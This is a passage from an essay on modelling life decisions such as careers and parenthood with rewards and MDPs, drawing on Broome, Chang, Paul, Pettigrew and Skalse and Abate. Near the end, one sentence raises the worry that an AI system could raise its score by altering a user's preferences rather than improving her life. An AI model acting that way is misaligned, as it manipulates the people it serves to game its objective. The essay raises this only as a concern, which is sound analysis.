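Another reply is that "better" is vague, like "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the matter. Broome argues in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that all incommensurate comparisons of value are vague in this way. He treats a vague term as a collection of precise ones, its *sharpenings*. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening.

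This idea is easy to apply to rewards. Suppose a person cares about income and artistic fulfilment, but her values are not precise enough to give each an exact weight. Any weight on art from 0.45 to 0.55 is an acceptable sharpening of her values, with the rest of the weight on income.

| Career | Income | Art | Value if art counts 0.45 | Value if art counts 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2 | 8 | 4.70 | 5.30 |
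| Law | 8 | 2 | 5.30 | 4.70 |
| Law with a small raise | 8.2 | 2 | 5.41 | 4.79 |
| Law with a large raise | 10 | 2 | 6.40 | 5.60 |

The small raise makes law better than it was on every sharpening of the person's values, but only the large raise makes law definitely better than music. On this view a person has a range of reward functions, and a modeller can solve the MDP for each of them. If the same step is optimal under all of them, the person can take it without making their values more precise.

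Broome's main formal argument used to be that if one option is definitely not better than another, it can't be vague whether the other is better. He now accepts counterexamples to this principle and relies more on the observation that hard cases come in degrees. As a legal career improves, its claim to be better than music seems to grow steadily. Vagueness explains this well, whereas a zone in which law is definitely neither better nor worse than music, nor equal to it, would interrupt that growth. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive.

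Chang thinks that such careers can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her argument starts from Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a row of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so those two are comparable. If a small difference in one respect can't make comparable artists incomparable, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the row, including Michelangelo. Since none of the usual three relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, there must be a fourth.

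Both of Chang's arguments rely on many small steps, like the fallacious proof that a man with a full head of hair is bald. In a later essay, Chang defends parity against the charge of vagueness. If we arbitrarily stipulate how two careers compare, the substantive question of how they compare is still open, whereas there seems to be nothing left to ask once we stipulate who counts as "bald".

*Incommensurable Values* also reports the opposite view, that language rules out such gaps. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue that whenever two things can be assessed for some quality, one has at least as much of it as the other. They treat this as part of the logic of words such as "more" and "better", like transitivity. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reject one set of their arguments, which starts from the principle that anything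 good is better than anything that isn't good.

On all three views, a person choosing between the two careers lacks the single set of numbers that an ordinary MDP needs, so this dispute matters less to the reward hypothesis than it seems to. If Dorr and colleagues are right, one career is at least as good as the other, but the person may still have no preference between them. If Broome is right, many reward functions fit the person equally well. If Chang is right, no reward function does, and Chang doubts that standard utility functions can model rational preferences.

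### Choosing without a ranking

She still has to choose. One rule, associated with the economist Amartya Sen, permits any option unless another available option is better. By this rule she may choose either law or music.

The difficulty comes when she can choose again. Suppose she takes the musical career, then switches to a legal career slightly worse than the one she turned down, then to a musical career slightly worse than her first. The rule permits each switch because she can't rank the two careers involved. She may then pay to return to the original musical career, since it is better than her present one, and she ends up where she began with less money.

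According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome argues that choosing law over music is also a decision against any worse career in music. She can change her mind later, but only by disowning the earlier choice. Chang holds that when options are on a par, a person can give herself a reason to stay with one by committing to it. On either view, the right action depends on what she has already turned down, so an MDP that followed it would have to record this in the state. The extra memory can stop her from switching back and forth between law and music, but it can't supply the missing ranking of the two.

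Some choices are easy even without a complete ranking. In a case adapted from the philosopher Caspar Hare, she has two offers that depend on the same coin toss. The first gives her law with a small bonus on heads and music with a small bonus on tails. The second gives her music on heads and law on tails, without a bonus. Whichever way the coin lands, she can't rank the two outcomes. Yet the first offer gives her the same chance of each career plus a bonus, and Hare recommends it. The independence axiom implies the same choice, because improving each prize in a lottery improves the lottery.

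### A separate reward for each good

Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent several rewards, such as one for income and one for art. A policy then has a vector of expected returns, one for each reward, instead of a single number. Peter Vamplew and colleagues defended this approach in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a 2022 reply to *Reward is enough*.

A vector lets a person describe her options before deciding how much each good matters. She can discard any career that is worse in every respect. But law usually wins on one dimension and music on another, so she needs a further rule to choose between them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, considers several:

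- put the goods in order of priority, and use a lower one only to break ties
- judge a policy by whichever good it serves worst
- count how many goods reach a set minimum
- maximise one good, provided that another reaches a minimum

They prove that a single reward can reproduce a rule's ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. None of the four rules does, except in degenerate cases such as a minimum that every policy meets.

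Suppose law has an expected return of 10 for income and 0 for art, and music has 0 for income and 10 for art. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss has an expected return of 5 for each good. Someone who judges a policy by the lower of its two expected returns gives law and music 0 each and the coin toss 5. But with a single reward, the coin toss is always worth the average of law and music, so no single reward can rank it above both.

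The proof requires the new reward to use the same states and discount factor and to rank every policy correctly. If the reward only had to make one policy optimal, a suitable reward would always exist, provided that policy picks a definite action in each state. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because, as with the walker on the cliff path, the order of the other policies matters when the best one can't be achieved. But a person with only two offers may care only about which is better.

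Several rewards can also express goals that a single reward cannot. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, returns to the two-state problem of Abel and colleagues, in which the only acceptable policies choose a different action in each state. An example could be someone who wants to alternate between the city and the country. Applied to this example, Miura's solution gives each year in the country two rewards, 1 and −1, and each year in the city zero for both. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first return must be at least 2 and the second at least −8, so the discounted number of country years must lie between 2 and 8. Alternating gives about 5.3 or 4.7, depending on where the person starts. Always living in the country gives 10 and never living there gives 0, so both fail.

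Miura proves that this method can pick out any set of policies that make no random choices, as long as no acceptable policy leads to exactly the same pattern of behaviour as an unacceptable one. It never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies, but there can be a huge number of those. With two actions in each of twenty states, there are more than a million such policies, acceptable and unacceptable together.

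Here the minimums are the choice rule. A policy is acceptable if it meets them, and the rule does not rank acceptable policies. Because the minimums apply to averages, someone who tosses a coin once and then spends her whole life in either the city or the country also passes. Her expected count is 5, although she never lives in both.

### A minimum standard for the family

A would-be musician might say, "I'll never let my family fall below this standard of living." The usual formal version is a *constrained MDP*, which maximises the expected return for one reward while keeping the expected returns for others above fixed minimums. Bowling and colleagues show that such a goal can violate independence and continuity. In their example, choosing left or right twice gives four possible histories. In the musician's case, the first reward stands for music and the second for the family's income relative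 to the minimum.

| History | Music | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 1 | −1 |
| Left, right | 0 | −1 |
| Right, left | 1 | −1 |
| Right, right | 0 | 1 |

The person wants as much music as possible, provided that the expected figure for the family is at least 0. She therefore prefers an even chance of "right, left" or "right, right" to the certainty of "left, left". The gamble gives an expected 0.5 for music and 0 for the family, so it meets the minimum. The certain option gives more music but leaves the family at −1.

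Now suppose that, whichever option she chooses, there is an even chance she will get "right, right" instead. The gamble then gives 0.25 for music and 0.5 for the family, and the other option gives 0.5 for music and 0 for the family. Both meet the minimum, so she reverses her choice and prefers the option with more music. This violates independence, because both options were mixed with the same alternative at the same odds.

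Continuity fails in a variation on their second example. She ranks the gamble above an even chance of "left, right" and "right, right", which also meets the minimum but brings no music. She ranks "left, left" last. Continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one. But any chance of "left, left" puts the family's expected figure below 0, which makes the mixture worse than the middle option. Without that chance, the mixture is the best option itself, which she ranks above the middle one.

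The constrained goal favours an even chance of music and security, but no weight on the family makes the sum of the two rewards single out that choice. If the weight is below 0.5, the sum favours music for certain, and if it is above 0.5, the sum favours security for certain. At exactly 0.5, music, security and every gamble between them have the same value.

All this is a sound objection to representing constrained MDPs with one reward, but a constrained MDP is a poor model of the musician's promise. Her preferred gamble leaves the family below the minimum half the time, while a promise that this will "never" happen is about actual outcomes, not their average.

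If she takes "never" literally and refuses any risk, her goal still violates continuity. Hardly anyone lives that way, since even driving to a rehearsal carries some risk of an accident that would impoverish the family. Suppose the musical career is worth 1 more than the secure one, and letting the family fall below the minimum subtracts 100. She will then accept a risk below 1% and refuse a higher one. A single reward can express these preferences, as long as the state includes the family's finances.

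### Caution in a life lived once

A person has only one career, so she can't rely on the average as an investor who makes thousands of small bets can. She may reasonably prefer a safe path to a gamble with a higher expected return. If the gamble is over money, the rewards can reflect her caution, because the second million may be worth less to her than the first. The model has a problem when she is cautious about the sum of the rewards itself.

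Bowling and colleagues describe an agent who first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by luck and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the two first rewards are equally likely, and the agent values a policy at its mean total reward minus three times the variance of that total, a measure of spread.

| Policy for the second step | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
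| Always take 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always take 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Take 1 after bad luck and 0 after good luck | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best policy offsets the first outcome. If the state doesn't record past luck, the agent can't follow that policy, and no Markov reward can make it score higher than every other policy. Adding the first reward to the state solves this. The modeller can then give a reward of 1 for choosing 1 after bad luck or 0 after good luck, and no reward otherwise.

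The repair gives the best policy here, but it doesn't express the whole goal. Under the same formula, a certain total of 1 is better than an even chance of 1 or 2. If we replace each option with an even chance of that option or a certain 2, the first is worth 0.75 and the second about 1.19, so the order reverses. A penalty on variance therefore also violates independence, and extra memory doesn't fix that.

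The advice is also odd because the agent turns down a reward after good luck just to make its total more predictable, even though taking the reward could never leave it with less. Few people would refuse a good second decade because the first had gone well.

A more sensible form of caution gives each extra unit of the total less weight than the one before. Suppose a person's first decade brings 0 or 20 with equal probability, and she values a life at the square root of its total. In the second decade, law adds 4 for certain, while music adds 10 or nothing with equal probability. If the state includes her total so far, the reward for the second decade is the increase in the square root:

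| Total after the first decade | Expected reward for law | Expected reward for music |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

She should choose law after a bad start, but can choose music after a good one. Her preferences satisfy the four standard axioms, so only the axiom about time fails. She needs to remember only one running total.

Rewards cannot express such caution without this extra memory. Skalse and Abate prove that if two reward functions rank all infinite histories in the same order, their returns differ only in zero point and unit. So no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root, the logarithm or any other curved function of another return. The proof assumes that both reward functions use the same discount factor, of at least 0.5, and that their rankings agree on every conceivable history, including those that could never occur in a given environment.

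The last assumption matters for a human life. Skalse and Abate point out that in an environment shaped like a tree, whose branches never rejoin, rewards at the ends of the branches can produce any transformation of the return. A person's life would have this shape if the state included everything about her past, because she would never be in the same state twice. Skalse and Abate object that a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to find such rewards, and that the rewards would not produce the same behaviour in a different environment. A lawyer who planned her caution around one country's pension rules would have the same problem after emigrating.

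### Keeping a way back open

Someone who leaves law for music may want to be able to return. Skalse and Abate call this kind of goal *modal* because it concerns what is possible rather than what happens. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started.

If she wants a way back only because she may use it, she doesn't need a special goal. The value function already includes the value of useful options, as with the degree that leads to a choice of occupations. A modal goal treats being able to go back as valuable in itself, even if she never does.

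In a known environment, an ordinary reward can express this. If former lawyers can return only while they hold a valid licence, the reward can penalise letting it lapse. But if the rules change and firms stop hiring anyone who has been away for five years, the same reward still penalises her for giving up a licence that is now useless. Skalse and Abate prove that for any modal goal and any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies correctly, but that no single reward does so in every environment unless the goal is modal in name only.

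They consider rewards specific to a single environment an unsatisfactory substitute, because someone would have to work out in advance every state from which return is possible. This is a serious problem for a robot in unfamiliar surroundings. A lawyer can probably list the few conditions that matter by asking her professional body about readmission, but she has to revise the list when the rules change.

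These results don't rule out machines pursuing such goals. Researchers have built learning methods for several of them, including priorities, minimum standards and some modal goals. These methods use more than an ordinary reward.

### Work and play at different discount rates

Even goods that a person is happy to add together can cause trouble if she discounts them differently. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who chooses between work and play every day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because she cares mostly about having fun today. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits come later anyway. Adding the two returns gives:

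| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow she faces the same table, so she plays again and puts work off for another day. If this continues, she ends up with the worst of the four plans, even though each of her two goals is consistent over time.

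Pitis proves that no method of combining goals avoids such problems in general if three conditions hold: the separate and combined preferences satisfy the standard axioms, plans made today agree with preferences tomorrow, and the combined preference ranks two options equally whenever all the separate ones do. Together, these conditions require all the goals to have the same discount factor.

The solution is to let the weights of the goals change with time, which adds one number per goal to the state. After the first day, the weight of play falls from 1 to 0.5 and that of work from 1 to 0.9, matching their discount factors. Playing again and then working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so she keeps to the plan.

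The drawback is that her preferences on the first day govern every later day. In a career, a person of fifty would have to balance work and leisure as she planned at twenty, even if she now wanted a day off. Pitis considers this a strong reason not to insist on consistency over a long period, and proposes that the weights inherited from the past should gradually give way to current ones. The person would then follow her original plan closely at first but wouldn't be bound by it for life.

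## Becoming a parent: choices that change what a person values

Becoming a parent can change what a person cares about, whereas someone who weighs work against play differently at fifty than at twenty still cares about both. A prospective parent also can't find out beforehand what the change will be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that this defeats the usual way of deciding whether to have a child. A companion article, *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting* (2015), applies the argument to having a first child.

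### An outcome without a value

The article describes a person who thinks about what it would be like for her to have a child, compares this with staying childless, and picks whichever seems better. Paul argues that neither choice is rational if she makes it this way:

1. To choose rationally by comparing outcomes, she must give each one at least an approximate value, and she needs evidence for it.
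2. The value of having a child depends largely on what it is like for her.
3. She can't know what it is like until she has a child.
4. She therefore has no rationally acceptable value for that outcome.
5. So she can't rationally decide in this way, either for a child or against.

The third premise relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, knows all the physics of colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. She learns what red looks like only when she leaves. According to Paul, a person without children is in the same position. Looking after a nephew can teach her how to change nappies, but not what it is like to raise a child of her own.

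Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches something a person can't learn in any other way. Tasting Vegemite for the first time meets this definition, though it has little effect on the rest of a person's life. Having a child is often *personally transformative* as well, which means it changes what it is like to be the parent, perhaps by replacing her core preferences.

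The first kind of change means that she can't fill in the reward for a year as a parent. The second means that the rewards that fit her now may no longer fit her once she is a parent, but an MDP has only one set of rewards. In reinforcement learning, an unknown reward is normally no obstacle, because the learner finds it out by trying. But nobody can try parenthood and then start afresh, as the robot that learned to lift a cube could after each attempt.

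Rules for decisions without known probabilities don't help here, because they still require the chooser to know how good or bad the outcomes would be. One such rule, the cautious *maximin* rule, picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. In an unfamiliar restaurant, it might favour the plain steak over the seafood. The diner can apply it because he has eaten steak and seafood before and knows roughly how good or bad each could be.

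Paul claims only that people can't rationally base the decision to have a child on what they think it will be like, not that having children is irrational. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, adds that the point about unknown values affects only some versions of decision theory. If utilities merely represent preferences, anyone who prefers to have a child already has a suitable utility for it. And if a theory is used to evaluate only the choice, not the reasoning, a man can meet its standard by taking an umbrella when he should, even if he takes it because Mary Poppins would. The objection therefore applies to the guidance reading but not to the representation reading.

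### Asking other parents

Pettigrew and several other philosophers reply that people can be uncertain about their own values in the same way as they are uncertain about the weather. He imagines himself deciding whether to apply to adopt a child. From talking to parents, he learns that 10% of them give parenthood a value of 10, 60% a value of 3 and 30% a value of −12. He still doesn't know what any of these lives is like, but he can use the shares as probabilities:

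0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

If a childless life is worth 0 and his application is certain to succeed, he shouldn't apply, even though 70% of parents value the experience positively. In MDP terms, he has split the state "parent" into three states with known rewards and used the transition probabilities to represent what he doesn't know.

Paul anticipates part of this reply. She objects that describing an outcome as "delicious" or "disgusting" doesn't specify how intense the experience will be. Pettigrew's version avoids this objection by using numbers instead of adjectives, but the numbers must be on his own scale, so he has to assume that a stranger's 10 means what a 10 would mean to him.

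Paul's main objection is that a person who decides by statistics leaves her own thoughts and feelings out of the decision. Suppose Sally has always thought that a child would make her happy. Paul cites surveys in which parents with children at home report lower life satisfaction on average, and people who never had children are about as satisfied as parents whose children have left home. Other studies find that fathers are more satisfied but mothers aren't, and Paul calls the evidence mixed. If Sally followed the averages in the first surveys, she would stay childless whatever she felt. In her book, Paul calls such a choice inauthentic.

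Pettigrew answers that he consults other parents because their reports are evidence about his own future values. Adopting the majority's opinion on a moral question is different, because that opinion is not evidence of what he himself thinks is right. His answer is convincing within its limits, and it also makes Sally's feelings relevant, since her lifelong wish for a child may put her in a group that enjoys parenthood more than average. It is hard to find out whether it does. Paul wrote in 2015 that research on which personal traits predict a happy parent was at an early stage.

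Pettigrew discusses a separate objection that the philosopher Sarah Moss bases on this difficulty. About 0.7% of living people will die within a year, but nobody can learn a particular 35-year-old man's risk from that figure, because the rate for his age may be quite different. Similarly, figures for all parents may not apply to adoptive parents, or to those with plenty of help from relatives. If only 20% of parents like him valued parenthood at −12 and 70% valued it at 3, the expected value would be 0.7 instead of −0.8, and he should apply.

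Moss holds that people should act only on probabilities that amount to knowledge. If someone deciding whether to apply knows only that the unhappy share is between 20% and 30%, the decision depends on their rule for imprecise probabilities. A permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one figure in that range, so they may apply or not. A strict rule allows only an option that is best under every figure, and neither applying nor not applying meets that condition. This limits how far an MDP can guide the decision, but predictions from career models have the same limit.

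Better data could narrow the range. In *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices*, Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) propose using AI to simulate how a particular person's life and values might develop after such a choice. The system would describe each possible life from the viewpoint of the person's future self. They argue that these descriptions would be closer to first-hand testimony than statistics are. Nobody has built such a system yet. Language models can already reproduce many of a person's survey answers, but predicting how parenthood would change those answers is much harder.

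Less information may sometimes be enough for a rational choice. Villiger (2021) argues in *A rational route to transformative decisions* that a person always knows the general shape of the range of possible values, even for an experience she has never had, and that she also knows the alternative, her present life. This knowledge can make a choice rational, and Villiger uses this argument to defend both gender transition and staying childless.

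Paul's own solution is to base the choice instead on whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. Someone who has never eaten durian, a fruit that people tend to love or hate, can decide whether she values finding out how it tastes. Pettigrew objects that this ignores everything else at stake. Eating the fruit and discovering its taste are the same act with the same outcomes, so a person who cares whether she will enjoy it still doesn't know the full value of eating it. Curiosity may be a good enough reason to try a fruit, but as a reason to have a child it would have to outweigh decades of consequences that Paul's approach leaves out.

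### Opting, converting and drifting

Even a parent who could predict her future perfectly would have to decide whose values to judge it by. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised this problem before Paul, in *Big Decisions* (2006). She compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. A decision is big in her sense if it meets four conditions:

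- it transforms the person, including the beliefs and desires by which she judges things
- she can't reverse it
- she makes it in full awareness that it will have these effects
- the option she rejects stays with her afterwards as the life she might have had

She calls it *opting* when a person faces such a choice and makes it, as a couple do when they compare life with and without a child. She contrasts opting with two other ways in which lives change. A person who *converts* is seized by a new conviction and no longer sees her old life as a real alternative. A person who *drifts* takes one small step after another and notices only later that she has become someone else. For example, she might take a temporary job in a bank, accept one promotion after another and realise at forty that she has become a banker.

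Ullmann-Margalit doubts that opting can be rational in the ordinary sense, because the person before the change and the person after it may each be consistent but judge by different standards. She tells of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child and became boring too, but he was happy. His later happiness doesn't settle whether he chose well, since his earlier self didn't want to become someone who would be happy that way.

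Drifting is easier to criticise with an MDP. Each small step may bring a slightly higher immediate reward than the alternative, but a person who drifts ignores the value of the state that step leads to. Converting causes no conflict when the person chooses, because their new preferences have already replaced the old ones.

### Learning to love a vocation

The philosopher Agnes Callard objects that accounts of this kind concentrate on a single decision, although people usually acquire new values over years. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people who work towards a value that they can't yet fully appreciate. A student nurse, for example, might not love the work but want to. She already understands steady pay as a reason to do the job, but if it were her only reason, she would have no cause to care more about her patients than the job required. She tries to care more because experienced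 nurses seem to find something in the work that she can't yet see.

Callard calls such reasons *proleptic*. For now, the student relies on motives she already has, such as admiration for a particular nurse, but treats them as stand-ins for a better reason she hopes to have later. She knows her present view of nursing is inadequate, so she doesn't use it as the final standard.

A modeller could treat the student's love of nursing as a quantity that grows with practice, like the strength of the habit in the experiment on drinking water. The researchers in that experiment knew why the habit was worth having, but the student can't yet say how much her future love of nursing is worth. At best, she could rely on the judgement of nurses she trusts, and she would have to revise that estimate as her own judgement improved. An MDP can describe her training, but she would have to supply this value at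 the start, and she expects to learn it only by the end.

Pettigrew also describes an easier case. Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to care about it slightly less and about frivolity slightly more. His friend Gail has the balance he wants, and he expects to become more like her if they spend time together. Giang already knows which values he would like to have, so he can give extra weight to the wishes of a future self who has them.

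### Weighting past, present and future selves

Pettigrew treats a person as a group made up of her selves at different times. When she decides, she uses her present beliefs about what will happen but takes a weighted average of the values that all these selves hold:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)]

Here a is an option and s is one way the world and her values might develop. P is the probability she now gives to s if she chooses a, and Uᵢ(s) is the utility that her self at time i gives to s. The weights α add up to 1. She averages utilities across her selves because any self whose values she ignored would have a complaint. She doesn't need to average their beliefs, because all her selves want true beliefs and none can complain if she uses the best information available now.

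His main example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer for her local council. Conservation work suits her present values better, since police work would leave her little room for self-direction. But people's values often adapt to their jobs, and she expects to value conformity more if she joins the police. Pettigrew suggests these utilities:

| Career | Past self | Present self | Future self in that career |
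|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If α is the weight given to her future self as a police officer, the police career is worth 2(1 − α) + 18α = 2 + 16α. The conservation career is worth 6 whatever the weights are.

| Weight of the future police officer | Police | Conservation | Better career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 6 | Conservation |
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 6 | Conservation |
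| 0.25 | 6.0 | 6 | Equal |
| 0.33 | 7.3 | 6 | Police |
| 1 | 18.0 | 6 | Police |

As with the discount factor in the work and study example, Aneri only has to know whether the weight is above 25%. But this threshold depends on how well police work would suit her future values. If that were 7 instead of 18, only slightly better than conservation work suits her now, the weight would have to be above 80%.

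Pettigrew offers several considerations for setting the weights. Past selves may deserve some weight because a person benefits from what they did for her. Distant selves may deserve less because they share fewer of her memories and beliefs. Selves whose values are far from her present ones may also deserve less. This counts against the police career, because the change in values that makes it so attractive to her later self also reduces that self's weight. On the other hand, most people choose careers when they are young, so they have many more future selves than past ones.

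Fernando can commit himself now to giving 10% of his pension to charity, but he expects that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. If the weights on his present and future wishes depended only on time, a strong enough wish in old age would always outweigh his present one. On Pettigrew's view, a more extreme wish also gets less weight because it is further from his present values, so Fernando should make the commitment. A standard MDP gives him no reason to commit himself, because it assumes that his later choices will serve the same rewards.

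A critic could object that this is unnecessary because Aneri's present preferences may already include how much she wants to respect her future values. Pettigrew accepts this objection for anyone who thinks that utilities merely represent preferences. But he is interested in how people form a preference, and to do that they have to compare the two sets of values somehow. His rule makes the comparison explicit, but it assumes that an 18 from one self and a 6 from another are on the same scale.

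An MDP can represent all these positions. The police career scores higher if the modeller adds Aneri's values to the state and scores each year by the values she holds in that year, but conservation scores higher if the modeller scores every year by her present values. The modeller can also use a weighted average of utilities as the reward. Writing her decision as an MDP therefore doesn't settle which career she should choose.

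A serious drawback of scoring each year by that year's values is that the planner can raise the total by changing the person's values instead of her life. Register and colleagues give the example of someone who knows she would wholeheartedly approve of life in a cult once she joined. The same worry applies to AI systems that can alter a user's preferences. Sutton and Barto avoid the problem by placing the reward outside the agent's control, but a person who chooses to take a job or have a child partly chooses the values she will later judge that choice by.

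Pettigrew also concedes that his rule can give different advice depending on how finely the modeller divides the possible outcomes. He therefore requires a description detailed enough to include everything that any of the person's selves will ever care about. This requirement is hard for a prospective parent to meet, because she can list "a child" as an outcome but not the particular child she may come to love more than any other.

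### Outcomes that nobody listed

The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed the modern theory of subjective expected utility, recognised this limit. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first would require a person to choose one policy for her whole life, considering everything that could happen. Savage thought people couldn't plan even a picnic this way and had to apply the theory to *small worlds*, simplified problems that ignore most distinctions between possible situations.

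Every MDP is a small world in this sense. *Shahar Hechtlinger*, an interview for the podcast Unraveling Behavior, returns to the picnic example. A planner may consider sun and rain but forget that a wasp could sting her or that her favourite band might be sitting on the next blanket. Such omissions are harmless if they don't change which option is best, but that is hard to check in a decision about a whole life.

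Economists have studied how people should revise their beliefs when they discover a possibility they hadn't thought of. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø derive a rule that keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. Suppose a student gives law a probability of 0.5, teaching 0.3 and unemployment 0.2, then hears of an occupation that didn't exist when she made her list. If she gives it a probability of 0.2, the others shrink to 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. The rule doesn't determine the 0.2 or how much the new occupation is worth to her. Before the discovery, she could at most have added a state called "something else" and guessed its value.

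Philosophers have a similar dispute about life plans. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a person's good depends on the most rational plan of life for her, the one she would choose after careful reflection with full knowledge of the relevant facts. Charles Larmore rejects this idea in *The Idea of a Life Plan* (1999), arguing that a good life includes goods that people neither planned nor expected, and that these can show them they were aiming at the wrong things.

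Rawls's defenders can reply that he didn't mean a rigid timetable. A rational plan, like a policy, leaves details open until more information arrives. This answers the complaint that plans are inflexible, but it is a weaker answer to Larmore, because a policy covers only the states that the planner has listed and depends on rewards that she chose beforehand. A student who finds her vocation by accident may need to replace both the list of states and the rewards.

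The Understanding Society post *Rational life plans and the stopping problem* recommends setting a direction step by step, with provisional goals that a person keeps examining. It tests this idea against a result about choosing from a series of options without going back to earlier ones. To have the best chance of getting the best option, a person should look at the first 37% without choosing, then take the next one that beats them all. The post concludes that such rules help with irreversible choices between options but not with choosing goals. The 37% rule requires a person to rank each new option against the earlier ones, and someone whose values are changing may rank them differently halfway through.

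### How people make such decisions

Many people make life-changing decisions without a full list of outcomes or stable values. Hechtlinger, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *The psychology of life's most important decisions*, argue that psychologists should study how they do it instead of reducing these decisions to small worlds such as monetary gambles. Their framework draws on personal narratives, books, online forums and news articles. It describes decisions along five dimensions, which can matter more or less in a given case. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How people make life's biggest decisions* (2025) matches each one with a strategy:

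| Dimension | Example | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting cues | Emigration offers safety but separates a family | Count the reasons for and against without weighting them |
| Change of self | Parenthood changes a person's values | Choose what fits the person you would ideally like to be |
| Uncertain experiential value | Leaving a long career may bring fulfilment or regret | Learn from people who have made a similar choice |
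| Irreversibility | A divorce is hard to undo | Test the waters with small, reversible steps |
| Risk | A move abroad may end in financial loss | Limit the possible harm, for example by securing housing first |

An MDP can represent these strategies more easily than the criticism of small worlds might suggest. Counting reasons means adding up rewards with equal weights. Testing the waters is optimal in an MDP whenever the value of the information from a small step outweighs the loss from delay. In Pettigrew's terms, choosing as one's ideal self gives all the weight to one imagined future self.

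Another of their strategies, *elimination by aspects*, doesn't fit a sum of rewards so well. Someone who wants to emigrate first rules out every country that is too far from her family, then those with poor job prospects, and so on until one is left. In an ordinary sum, a large enough gain on one reward makes up for a loss on another, but here no salary is high enough to make her reconsider a country she ruled out for distance.

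Regret can also guide a decision. Hechtlinger reconstructs how Jeff Bezos decided to leave a secure job and start an internet company. He imagined himself at 80 and asked whether he would regret trying. He wouldn't, so he asked whether he would regret not trying, and he would. She emphasises inaction because in the long run people tend to regret what they didn't do more than what they did. The method needs no utilities, but it fails in one of Pettigrew's examples. Cheragh could write a novel that meets her present standards, but writing it would raise those standards and make her wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. If she follows the method, she first considers whether she would regret writing and so decides not to, although she would regret that too.

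Trying a choice in small steps also has limits. A lawyer can spend a month in a school before she becomes a teacher, but nobody can have a child for a month, and Paul denies that looking after other people's children is similar enough. Even where a trial is possible, it may begin to change a person's values before she has decided whether she wants them to change, and if she never decides, she is drifting rather than testing the choice.

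Hechtlinger and her co-workers asked roughly a thousand people in the UK how they had made important decisions in the previous two years. These decisions commonly concerned family, relationships, work and moving home. Most people said they had used simple strategies, often ones that involve no trade-offs. But when asked how someone else should make the same decision, most recommended a more complex method that weighs advantages against disadvantages.

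*How people make the most important decisions in their lives* (Hechtlinger, Hertwig and Schulze, 2025) reports five studies from the UK, the US, India, Nigeria and Germany. People in all five countries relied mainly on simple strategies, and those who did were as satisfied with the outcome as those who used more complex ones. Most people in the Western countries still recommended the complex strategies to others, but this gap between practice and advice didn't appear in India or Nigeria.

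The results are good evidence against the descriptive claim that people maximise expected utility in their biggest decisions, although they depend on what people remember and are willing to report. They are weaker evidence that simple strategies work as well. Participants chose their own strategies, and those who deliberated longest may have faced the hardest decisions. Hechtlinger also suspects that people find ways to justify choices they can't reverse. A parent or an emigrant who reports being satisfied may also be judging the decision by values she acquired because of it.

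## An AI agent working for months on a person's goal

AI agents could do some of the planning for people who find it hard to plan their lives. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes agents that would help a user get fit or learn a language over months or years.

The chatbots of the time mostly answered a request and carried little over to the next conversation. The proposed agents would learn from one long stream of experience, and they could accept a short-term loss for later success. Silver and Sutton also prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, while an expert may have judged only the recipe. An expert who rates a chatbot's health advice has to guess its results, so a system trained on such ratings can't discover good advice that the expert underrates.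 According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding.

### The fitness goal as an MDP

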